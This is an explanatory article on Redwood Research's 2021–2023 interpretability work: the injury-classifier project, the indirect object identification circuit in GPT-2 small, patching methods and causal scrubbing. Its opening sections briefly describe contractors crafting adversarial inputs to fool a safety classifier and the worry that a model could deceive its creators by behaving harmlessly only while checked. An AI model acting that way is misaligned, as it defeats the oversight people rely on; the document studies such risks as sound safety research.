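# Redwood Research's interpretability work, 2021–2023: the indirect object identification circuit, causal scrubbing and REMIX

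## Why Redwood turned to interpretability, and the concepts its work uses

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. From late 2021 to early 2023 it put much of its effort into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network performs well. Nobody writes the algorithms down, and people can't tell what they are just by looking at the weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

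### A new nonprofit and its first project

In 2021 Redwood was new and small. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, called it "a new research institution" when recommending four grants totalling $9.42 million. Redwood had six full-time technical staff that September, when Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, described its first project in the post *Redwood Research's current project*.

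The team had a language model that continued snippets of fan fiction, and wanted it never to describe anyone getting injured. They trained a second model, a classifier, on continuations that contractors had labelled, and sampled continuations until the classifier passed one as safe. The hard part was ruling out every failure. Contractors searched for adversarial inputs, meaning text written so that the classifier would wrongly pass an injury as harmless, and the team used what they found to make the classifier more robust. Shlegeris saw injuries as a stand-in for behaviour that a much more powerful system must never show, such as deceiving its creators. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, had suggested a project along these lines.

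Redwood Research later described its goal in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious completion. The team did not reach that goal. Years afterwards, talking with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris recalled that the methods beat the baseline somewhat, but not hugely.

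### The turn to interpretability

In late 2021, Redwood's leaders thought the classifier project had gone pretty well. They kept some of the staff on adversarial training and moved the rest to interpretability.

Anthropic, then a very young AI company, had a hand in this. Chris Olah and his collaborators there had shared their unpublished work on transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and Elhage and colleagues published it that December. Shlegeris thought the direction promising on general grounds. He also thought it suited him: as Shlegeris and Greenblatt recount, he saw himself as "pretty mathy", better than most people in AI safety at inventing mathematical concepts and designing experiments around them. Christiano, whom the team consulted often, found the plan reasonable and had some first ideas for research directions. (Shlegeris has since come to regret the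 decision.)

Redwood hoped that researchers could learn to read a model's computation well enough to check whether the model was planning to act against them, and decline to deploy it if so. They might even be able to alter the model so that its goals were benign. An output classifier can't provide a comparable check, because a model waiting for a chance to cause harm may produce only harmless outputs while anyone is checking.

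Researchers were still very far from that goal. Elhage and colleagues had reverse-engineered models that had at most two layers and lacked a major type of component. GPT-3, the best-known large model at the time, had 96 layers.

### One sentence through a transformer

Redwood's best-known result concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like larger language models, it takes some text, such as "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

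The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here there are nine, counting the full stop. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which is the sum of one vector for the token's identity and one for its position. That sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. The stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel.

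GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer has two parts. The first consists of 12 attention heads working in parallel. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and a head does so in three steps. At each position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying the residual stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix of learned weights. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1:

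$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

(GPT-2 also rescales the scores by a constant.) Finally it averages the values using those weights and projects the result back into the residual stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

If a head at the second "cat" gives weight 0.9 to "sat", then nine tenths of what it writes there comes from the value at "sat". Queries and keys determine where the head gets information, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two questions are separate, and much of Redwood's analysis depends on studying them one at a time.

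The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small conventional network that processes each position on its own. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their toy models, partly to keep the models simple and partly because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "sat" has a logit of 14 and "ran" has 12, the model gives "sat" about 7.4 times the probability of "ran", since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.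 Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can also estimate how much each head directly raised or lowered a given logit, though the rescaling keeps this from being exact.

### Circuits, and the induction head as an example

Redwood used the word "circuit" to mean a piece of this machinery. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, which they measured on a chosen set of sentences built from templates. The circuit describes the model only on those sentences, and a head that does nothing on them may do a great deal on other text.

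In Olah's earlier work on circuits, the nodes were features, meaningful directions in the space of a network's internal vectors. One direction might track whether a passage is in French. Redwood's definition is easier to work with because the architecture specifies every head, 144 of them in GPT-2 small, whereas researchers have to discover features. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that it is also coarser. Researchers can know that a head belongs to a circuit without knowing what information it carries, and a single head can carry several kinds at once.

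The best-understood circuit in 2021 had just two heads, and the cat sentence is enough to show it at work.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before. At the first "sat" it writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "cat".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second "cat". Its query matches keys that carry the mark "preceded by cat". The key at "sat" now carries it, so the head attends to "sat", copies that token's identity and raises the logit for "sat".

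The general pattern is A B … A, followed by a prediction of B, whatever A and B are. The mechanism needs at least two layers, because the second head's keys depend on the first head's output. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. An earlier head's output can also feed into a later head's queries, which, like keys, affect where the later head attends, or into its values, which affect what information it moves.

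In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for induction heads by feeding models a repeated sequence of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit. Random tokens give no help to a head that merely copies plausible-looking words. They showed in detail how the mechanism works in two-layer models without MLPs. For large models, they suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but their evidence was mainly correlational.

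### Switching a component off

Researchers test whether a head matters by replacing its output and watching how the model's output changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement they choose.

Suppose an induction head writes only two numbers at the second "cat" instead of 768. The first is 5 on every sentence. The second measures how strongly the head pushes the prediction towards "sat" if positive, or towards "ran" if negative. On four such sentences the head writes (5, 2), (5, −2), (5, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (5, 0.5). The first pair comes from the sentence about the cat that sat, and the second from "The cat ran to the door. The cat".

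| Intervention on "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" | What later components receive |
|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation over the four sentences | (5, 0.5) |
| Activation patching from the "ran" sentence | (5, −2) |

Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, but zero has no special meaning in the network. If a later layer has learned to subtract the constant 5, it now computes −5, a value that never occurred in training, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to cats. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and suspected an effect of this kind. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for its main experiments, but calls zero "an arbitrary value" and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

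Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The constant 5 remains, so the later layer works normally, and most of the push towards "sat" disappears. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set. All four sentences here repeat a word, so if the 5 is the head's signal that a word has repeated, mean ablation leaves that signal in place. Removing it would require a reference set without repeats. The average can also be a value that no real input produces, as 0.5 is here.

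Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it gave on another input. In the example, the push reverses and the model leans towards "ran". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it because the experimenter can choose what changes. Their example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark, while using the same prompt in Italian shows which handle the language. Ablation would disturb both at once. Redwood built on the technique with path patching, which restricts the replacement to chosen routes between components, and resampling ablation, which draws the second input at random.

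The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Patching activations from a corrupted input, one that lacks the key information, into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy cases to show that these tests can give very different answers. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does no harm. In the second case, a researcher who ran only the corrupting experiment would conclude that neither component matters, even though the behaviour needs at least one of them. Real models contain such pairs, since some heads take over when another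 head fails.

### How to tell whether an explanation is right

All these experiments test an explanation one piece at a time, and an explanation can pass many of them and still be wrong. It may leave out components that contribute to the behaviour, or list the right components but misdescribe the information they carry. It is easy to read too much into attention patterns, since a head that attends to "sat" might be moving the word, its position or something nobody has thought of. Wang and colleagues warned that explanations of model behaviour can easily mislead.

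Testing a whole circuit at once means disabling everything outside it and measuring the performance that remains, and the result again depends on what replaces the disabled parts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that scores for published circuits are sensitive to such choices, so a circuit's score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit. Redwood's researchers encountered this problem early, and it recurs in all of their interpretability projects. They wanted to quantify how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, using a test strict enough that a wrong explanation would score badly.

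## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In 2022 Wang and colleagues set out to trace how GPT-2 small performs one task, from input to output. In their task, the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John is the subject. A program could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and printing the other, and the team concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this.

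### The task and the comparison set

The team wrote 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", where [A] is the right answer. They also used each template with the first two names swapped. They filled the placeholders with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, all one token long so that positions line up across prompts.

They measured performance by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. Ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than predicting "Mary" outright. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's plain accuracy on the task at about 80%.

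The team also needed prompts with no right answer, so they filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over these prompts, a method called mean ablation. In an earlier version of the work, they averaged over the two-name prompts instead. Those averages still carried the signal that a name had repeated, so knocking out the heads that detect the repetition seemed to have little effect.

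### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once. If the logit difference drops, the head might be acting on the output directly or through any number of other heads. Path patching separates these routes. The experimenter picks a sender head and one or more receivers, which can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. The method then takes four runs of the model:

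1. Run the model on a three-name prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from run 1 and every other head frozen at its output from run 2. Record what the receivers would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded values at the receivers, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

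Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route that passes through them, but the MLPs still recompute, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through MLPs. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Working backwards from the output

The team started at the end of the model and looked for the heads that directly affect the two names' logits. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, strongly raise the correct name's logit relative to the other's. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from 0.) At the final "to", these heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The more strongly they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit.

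Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which the team called negative name movers, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. They hurt performance on this task. Removing both from the finished circuit raised its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the team used path patching into their queries and found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the team patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. They act at the final "to" and attend mostly to the second "John".

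They might be passing on either of two things: the subject's identity ("avoid John") or its place ("avoid the position of the first John"). In normal prompts the two always agree, so the team built prompts that pull them apart and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", keeps the subject's identity and changes its place. Replacing all the names with random ones keeps the place and loses the identity. The resulting logit differences were:

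| Identity signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (points to Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position matters more than twice as much as identity, and inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John". The heads in effect pass along a pointer to a position. Lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, which suggests that the pointer encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", though the team considered their evidence for this weak.

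The S-inhibition heads barely attend to the first "John", so earlier heads must supply its position. The team found two kinds of these earlier heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after it, "went", and depend on previous-token heads, as in the cat example. An induction head would normally use this match to predict "went" again. Here, later heads use its output to locate the first "John", but the team did not work out how.

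The researchers checked that the position signal starts with these heads. Patching them with their outputs from prompts where the position was changed lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads in the same way. Patching from prompts with a different subject in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

### Mary and John in the finished circuit

1. At "went", the previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the preceding token was "John".
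2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John". The induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) attend to "went", whose keys now carry the mark from step 1. Both groups write information about the first John's position.
3. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and bring that information across.
4. Also at "to", the name movers' queries now steer them away from "John". They attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while the negative name movers push it part of the way back down.

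Three of the heads in step 2 (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurrier attention patterns, and the team labelled them "fuzzy". They act mainly on the S-inhibition heads' keys and seem to amplify the position signal.

### The backup heads

These steps involve 18 heads. The team found the other eight unexpectedly, when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

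Other heads had changed their behaviour. The negative name movers pushed "Mary" down less, and head 10.7 began to push it up. The team repeated path patching on the damaged model and selected eight more heads that now favoured the correct name, which they called backup name movers. Four look much like ordinary name movers. The other four vary, and one tends to copy "John". The team guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

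At least two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be backups in the ordinary sense, because their output is the same whether or not the name movers are working. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which re-tests the backup effect on this circuit, excludes them because they share a layer with name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't respond to each other, and the remaining name mover is in a later layer.

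With the backups, the preprint's abstract counts 26 heads in seven classes. The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues counts 28, also in seven.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The team wanted to score the whole circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after knocking out everything outside $C$. MLPs are not part of the test and keep running throughout. The team proposed three criteria:

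- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In words, the circuit and the model should still match after losing the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Each head should matter at least once some others are gone.

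Completeness is meant to detect redundancy. If either of two mechanisms is enough for a task, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model would make the circuit fail, while the model could still do the task using the other mechanism.

The circuit's logit difference was 3.10 against the model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some passed narrowly, and the weakest contributed about 1% of the original logit difference.

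The circuit did less well on completeness. The team could not try every subset of the 26 heads, so they tried random subsets and whole classes, and the circuit tracked the model closely on both. Then they ran a greedy search, building $K$ one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. It found sets with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, which means that removing a few heads could make the circuit and the model differ by 87% of the original logit difference, the effect the circuit was supposed to explain. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

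Faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit to a simpler one. The team built a naive circuit about half the size, without backup heads, negative name movers or fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. The full circuit did better in tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads, but both circuits scored similarly badly under the greedy search.

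### Fooling the model, and what stayed unexplained

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. The team tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The share of prompts on which the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The share was 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, so the added length did not cause the increase.

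One author took about an hour to think of the attack. The team admitted that someone could have found it without the circuit, given enough effort. The circuit doesn't fully explain why the attack works either, because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a token that the original prompts don't contain. Still, the attack tested a falsifiable prediction about the model's behaviour, and the prediction held.

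The largest gap in the circuit is that it doesn't explain what any of the MLPs compute. Knocking out the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the others together brings it to −1.1. The team also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they did not trace the mechanisms to individual weights. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found a similarly small set of heads writing to the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

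The team also deliberately chose an easy task, a crisp, rule-like behaviour that they expected to be able to explain. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They suspected that most of what language models do consists of many small heuristics spread over many components. Their success on this task is weak evidence that the same methods would work on the behaviour safety researchers worry about.

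### Two reviews

LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, reviews older posts each year, and the team's post about this work received two detailed reviews. Neel Nanda, whose review won a $100 prize in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, gave it a 9. Lawrence Chan, whose review appears in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, gave it a 4. The gap is smaller than it looks, because *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* defines 9 as "extremely important" and 4 as "important".

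Nanda valued the work most as a starting point. It was the first time he had seen anyone use patching to uncover a circuit, and the first time he had seen backup heads or negative heads. He thought even a single example of either was worth knowing about. He also liked the narrow focus, which lets researchers ignore what a head does on other text. But he thought the search for further circuits was reaching diminishing returns.

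Chan, who co-authored causal scrubbing and had helped the team answer the conference's peer reviewers, agreed that the paper mattered for the field. But he noted that early drafts had not made clear that the task was only to rank "Mary" above "John". He thought the circuit was probably overfitted to the average logit difference, since it does badly when judged by how closely it matches the model on each prompt. He also thought the circuit was incomplete. A causal scrubbing test by one of the paper's authors supports this, as it recovered at most half of the logit difference.

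His broadest objection is to percentages like 87% in general. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10, the model 2.1 and the explanation 2.6. The explanation recovers 93.7% of the performance, but a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also reach a loss of 2.6. An explanation could therefore score very well and still miss everything that makes the larger model more capable.

### Later tests of the circuit

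*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* confirms Chan's worry about averages. The middle half of the faithfulness scores for individual prompts spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent. If a model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two prompts and a circuit's is 7 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit's average faithfulness is 100% even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt.

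The average score also depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues got 87% by mean-ablating whole heads at particular token positions. Scores are lower when activations are resampled from the three-name prompts instead of averaged over them, or when heads are ablated at every position. But the hypothesis was about specific connections between heads, and ablating those connections instead of whole heads pushes the median well above 100%. This result is the most troubling because the test that produced it best matches the hypothesis.

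A stricter approach is to ask whether the circuit passes or fails. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, derived three tests from what an ideal circuit should do:

- The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
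- No connection in the circuit should be superfluous.

Circuits that researchers had compiled into small models passed all three tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and the researchers could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. It still matched the model better than random circuits did, even those with 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues concluded that circuits like this one fall short of the ideal but are very different from random subnetworks.

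Other researchers have tested whether circuits found on one version of the task also work on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this using a fast automatic method to find the circuits. A circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of −0.62 on prompts with three people. But its faithfulness was only 0.07 on the prompts it came from, so the result may reflect a poor circuit more than a failure to generalise.

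The evidence across models is clearer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five copies that a Stanford project trained from different random starting points. GPT-2 small needs three heads to score 0.9 on the paper's test of sufficiency. Each copy needs only two, and only one pair in each copy reaches that score. These counts don't contradict the 26 heads in the published circuit, because far fewer heads can suffice for a behaviour than take part in it. But they mean that the published circuit describes one trained network, and that retraining the same architecture can produce a different solution.

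The circuit explains how the model gets the answer right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits also account for the model's mistakes. The paper starts from the published head groups, then adds and removes heads at particular positions, looking for a smaller circuit that matches the model's correct and incorrect answers.

Later work has often used the circuit as a benchmark. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, expands the task to 43 templates and keeps the three-name comparison set. It scores circuit-finding methods over a range of circuit sizes instead of relying on one number. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on MIB, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. These methods find the components, but *Can Language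 Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what the components do still largely requires human analysis.

Researchers now want AI agents to do that part too, but the circuit has become too well known to be a good test of them, because an agent that reports the right heads may be recalling the published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows OpenAI's GPT-5 reciting the circuit from memory, including name movers, S-inhibition heads and individual head numbers, though it credits the work to Anthropic.

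## Causal scrubbing: scoring an explanation by what it says can be swapped

The 87% faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit tests whether the team picked the right heads, but not whether they correctly explained what those heads do. Someone who listed the same 26 heads but gave a completely wrong account of the S-inhibition heads would have got the same score.

In 2022 Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood published *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced a test that covers both. The test relies on the fact that any explanation of a model implies that some of its internal values are interchangeable. If a head records only whether a name has repeated, then its output on one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well in another. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Chan and his colleagues wanted something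 like the automatic tests that programmers run on their code, so that judging an explanation would depend less on one researcher's intuition.

### What counts as a hypothesis

To run the test, researchers have to write their explanation down as three things:

- $G$, a graph of the model's computations and the arrows between them, like the one Wang and colleagues used to define their circuit. It usually ends with the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the right one.
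- $I$, an interpretation graph, which is a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand.
- $c$, a map from the nodes of $I$ to the nodes of $G$.

The map must send different nodes of $I$ to different nodes of $G$, and every arrow in $I$ needs a matching arrow in $G$. If nothing in $I$ maps to some part of the model, the hypothesis is that this part doesn't matter for the behaviour.

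Researchers can draw $G$ however they like, as long as it gives the same outputs as the model on the whole dataset. For example, they might split a head's output into the part their theory predicts and an error term, then claim that only the predicted part matters. To claim that a node represents "yes" or "no", they need only claim that all the "yes" activations are interchangeable with each other, and all the "no" activations with each other, without specifying how the model encodes either.

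### The algorithm on a toy model

The authors' toy model takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. According to the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the two results. Node C also feeds into D, but doesn't matter. Here is what the hypothesis implies about swapping activations between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

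| Node | Feature it should represent | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Swap permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number above 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Second number above 3 | Yes | No | No |
| C | Nothing relevant | – | – | Yes |
| D | Either number above 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing replacements at random from everything the hypothesis permits. One run might go like this, with (5, 6, 7) as the reference input:

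1. For D, draw an input that has the same answer as the reference, such as (8, 0, 4). D's activation should now match this input.
2. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3. Here (5, 6, 7) itself would do.
3. For B, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on the second number, which is not above 3. This rules out (5, 6, 7), but (1, 2, 9) works.
4. For C, take the activation from any input at all.
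5. Give A the 5 from (5, 6, 7), and fill its other two slots from a random input. Give B the 2 from (1, 2, 9), and fill its other slots from another random input.
6. Compute A and B, pass the results to D along with C's activation, and compare the model's answer with the right answer for the reference.

The model's answer now depends on pieces of five inputs, but it should still be "yes" if the hypothesis is correct. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs.

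Suppose the researchers had left B out of the hypothesis. The algorithm would feed B random numbers, and the model would make mistakes on inputs such as (2, 6, 7), where the second number is above 3 but the first is not. The scrubbed loss would rise, and the researchers would know they had missed something.

Shlegeris later wondered whether the team had needed a recursive algorithm. He decided that it had, because he saw no way to get a single number for a whole explanation without applying every intervention at once.

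### Why the replacements come from real inputs

When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the component could be removed entirely. Resampling ablation tests this claim directly by replacing the component's output with its output on a random other input, which is normal for that component but unrelated to the right answer.

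Mean ablation can mislead here because it can change a model's performance for reasons unrelated to what the ablated component computes. For example, a model that predicts a quantity might guess higher whenever one component is set to its average. Mean ablation would then appear to improve the model on data where it usually guesses too low, and to harm it on data where it usually guesses too high.

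Backup components cause a different problem. Redwood's researchers imagined a model that normally uses components M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation causes M3 to take over, and M2 appears useless. Resampling keeps M2 active but with the wrong information, so performance drops and M2's role becomes visible. The name movers in GPT-2 small have backups, so this worry is more than hypothetical.

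### Turning the loss into a score

The authors reported the result as performance recovered:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss in a condition where the explanation accounts for nothing. The score can be negative, and can exceed 100% if scrubbing removes something that was increasing the loss. It depends heavily on the baseline, and Redwood's experiments did not all use the same one.

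### The parenthesis checker

The first test used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team had already studied this model by hand and believed it checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. They broke this account into three claims.

- **Claim 1:** Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks the nesting.
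- **Claim 2:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get what they need from the first parenthesis and from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of parentheses that are open.
- **Claim 3:** Head 2.1 combines separate nesting checks from every position in the string.

For the baseline, the team shuffled the right answers among the strings.

| Claims tested | Loss | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% |
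| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |
| Baseline | 4.30 | 0% |

Scores fall as the claims become more detailed, because added detail permits more swaps, which gives the claims more ways to be wrong. Redwood Research judged the claims to be reasonably accurate, but not completely.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. It would score 87% on this scale, well above the full explanation. The baseline loss is so high because the model's predictions are extremely confident, so shuffling the answers produces large losses.

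The team later acknowledged they should have included this comparison. They still thought the explanation was meaningful, because the scrubbed model also stays very confident and a few confident mistakes can dominate the loss. The accuracy figures give this view some support, since the fully scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%.

### Induction heads

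The second test used a two-layer language model without MLPs and text where induction was likely to help. The team set the baseline by replacing the two induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A score of 50% means the explanation recovers half of that 0.053 gap, which makes this scale much more demanding than the one for parentheses.

In the standard account of induction, the induction head's queries and values come straight from the tokens, and its keys come from a previous-token head. The claim about values scored 90% when tested alone, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. When tested together, the three claims scored 35%.

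The team then revised the account step by step:

- They let the induction heads use the typical effect of every first-layer head on the current or previous token. This raised the score to 62%.
- They let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, so that a head could look for a longer match. This brought it to 76%.
- Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. The team treated them as if they attended only to the current token, and reached 86%.

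An intermediate version scored 91%, but only by leaving several heads unscrubbed, and the team preferred the more specific 86% version. Even that version is mostly a list of which paths matter, and the team conceded that people couldn't fully understand it. Still, they learned that the two-head explanation from the cat sentence, though correct about part of what these heads do, leaves out most of what makes them useful in this model. Many researchers had considered the mechanism solved.

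### The indirect object circuit

One of the circuit's discoverers later applied causal scrubbing to it and reported the results in a comment. He tried two setups.

In one test, he kept only the connections in the published circuit diagram, separating queries, keys and values at each token position, but let MLPs operate anywhere along those connections. This is the fairest test of the original claim, because the team had never tried to explain the MLPs. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points.

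In the other, he left intact all the computation leading up to certain inputs of the circuit, but inside the circuit he preserved only direct connections between heads, with no MLPs in between. The model kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

The standard deviations describe how much individual results vary, not how uncertain the averages are. If the results followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name about a fifth of the time in the first setup and more than a third of the time in the second. The intact model does so on only 0.7% of prompts, though its logit difference also varies, by around 40% of the average.

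The drop from 87% to 50% has at least two likely causes. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs instead of averages, and it removes connections between the circuit's heads that the diagram doesn't include. The original test left those connections intact.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A wrong explanation can still get a high score, although a low score does show that something is wrong. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish them. Strongly correlated features are nearly as hard to distinguish. In an early version of the parenthesis hypothesis, the team left out the check on the first parenthesis and still scored 88%. Adding it raised the score to 93%, but the team couldn't have identified the missing check from the 88% alone.

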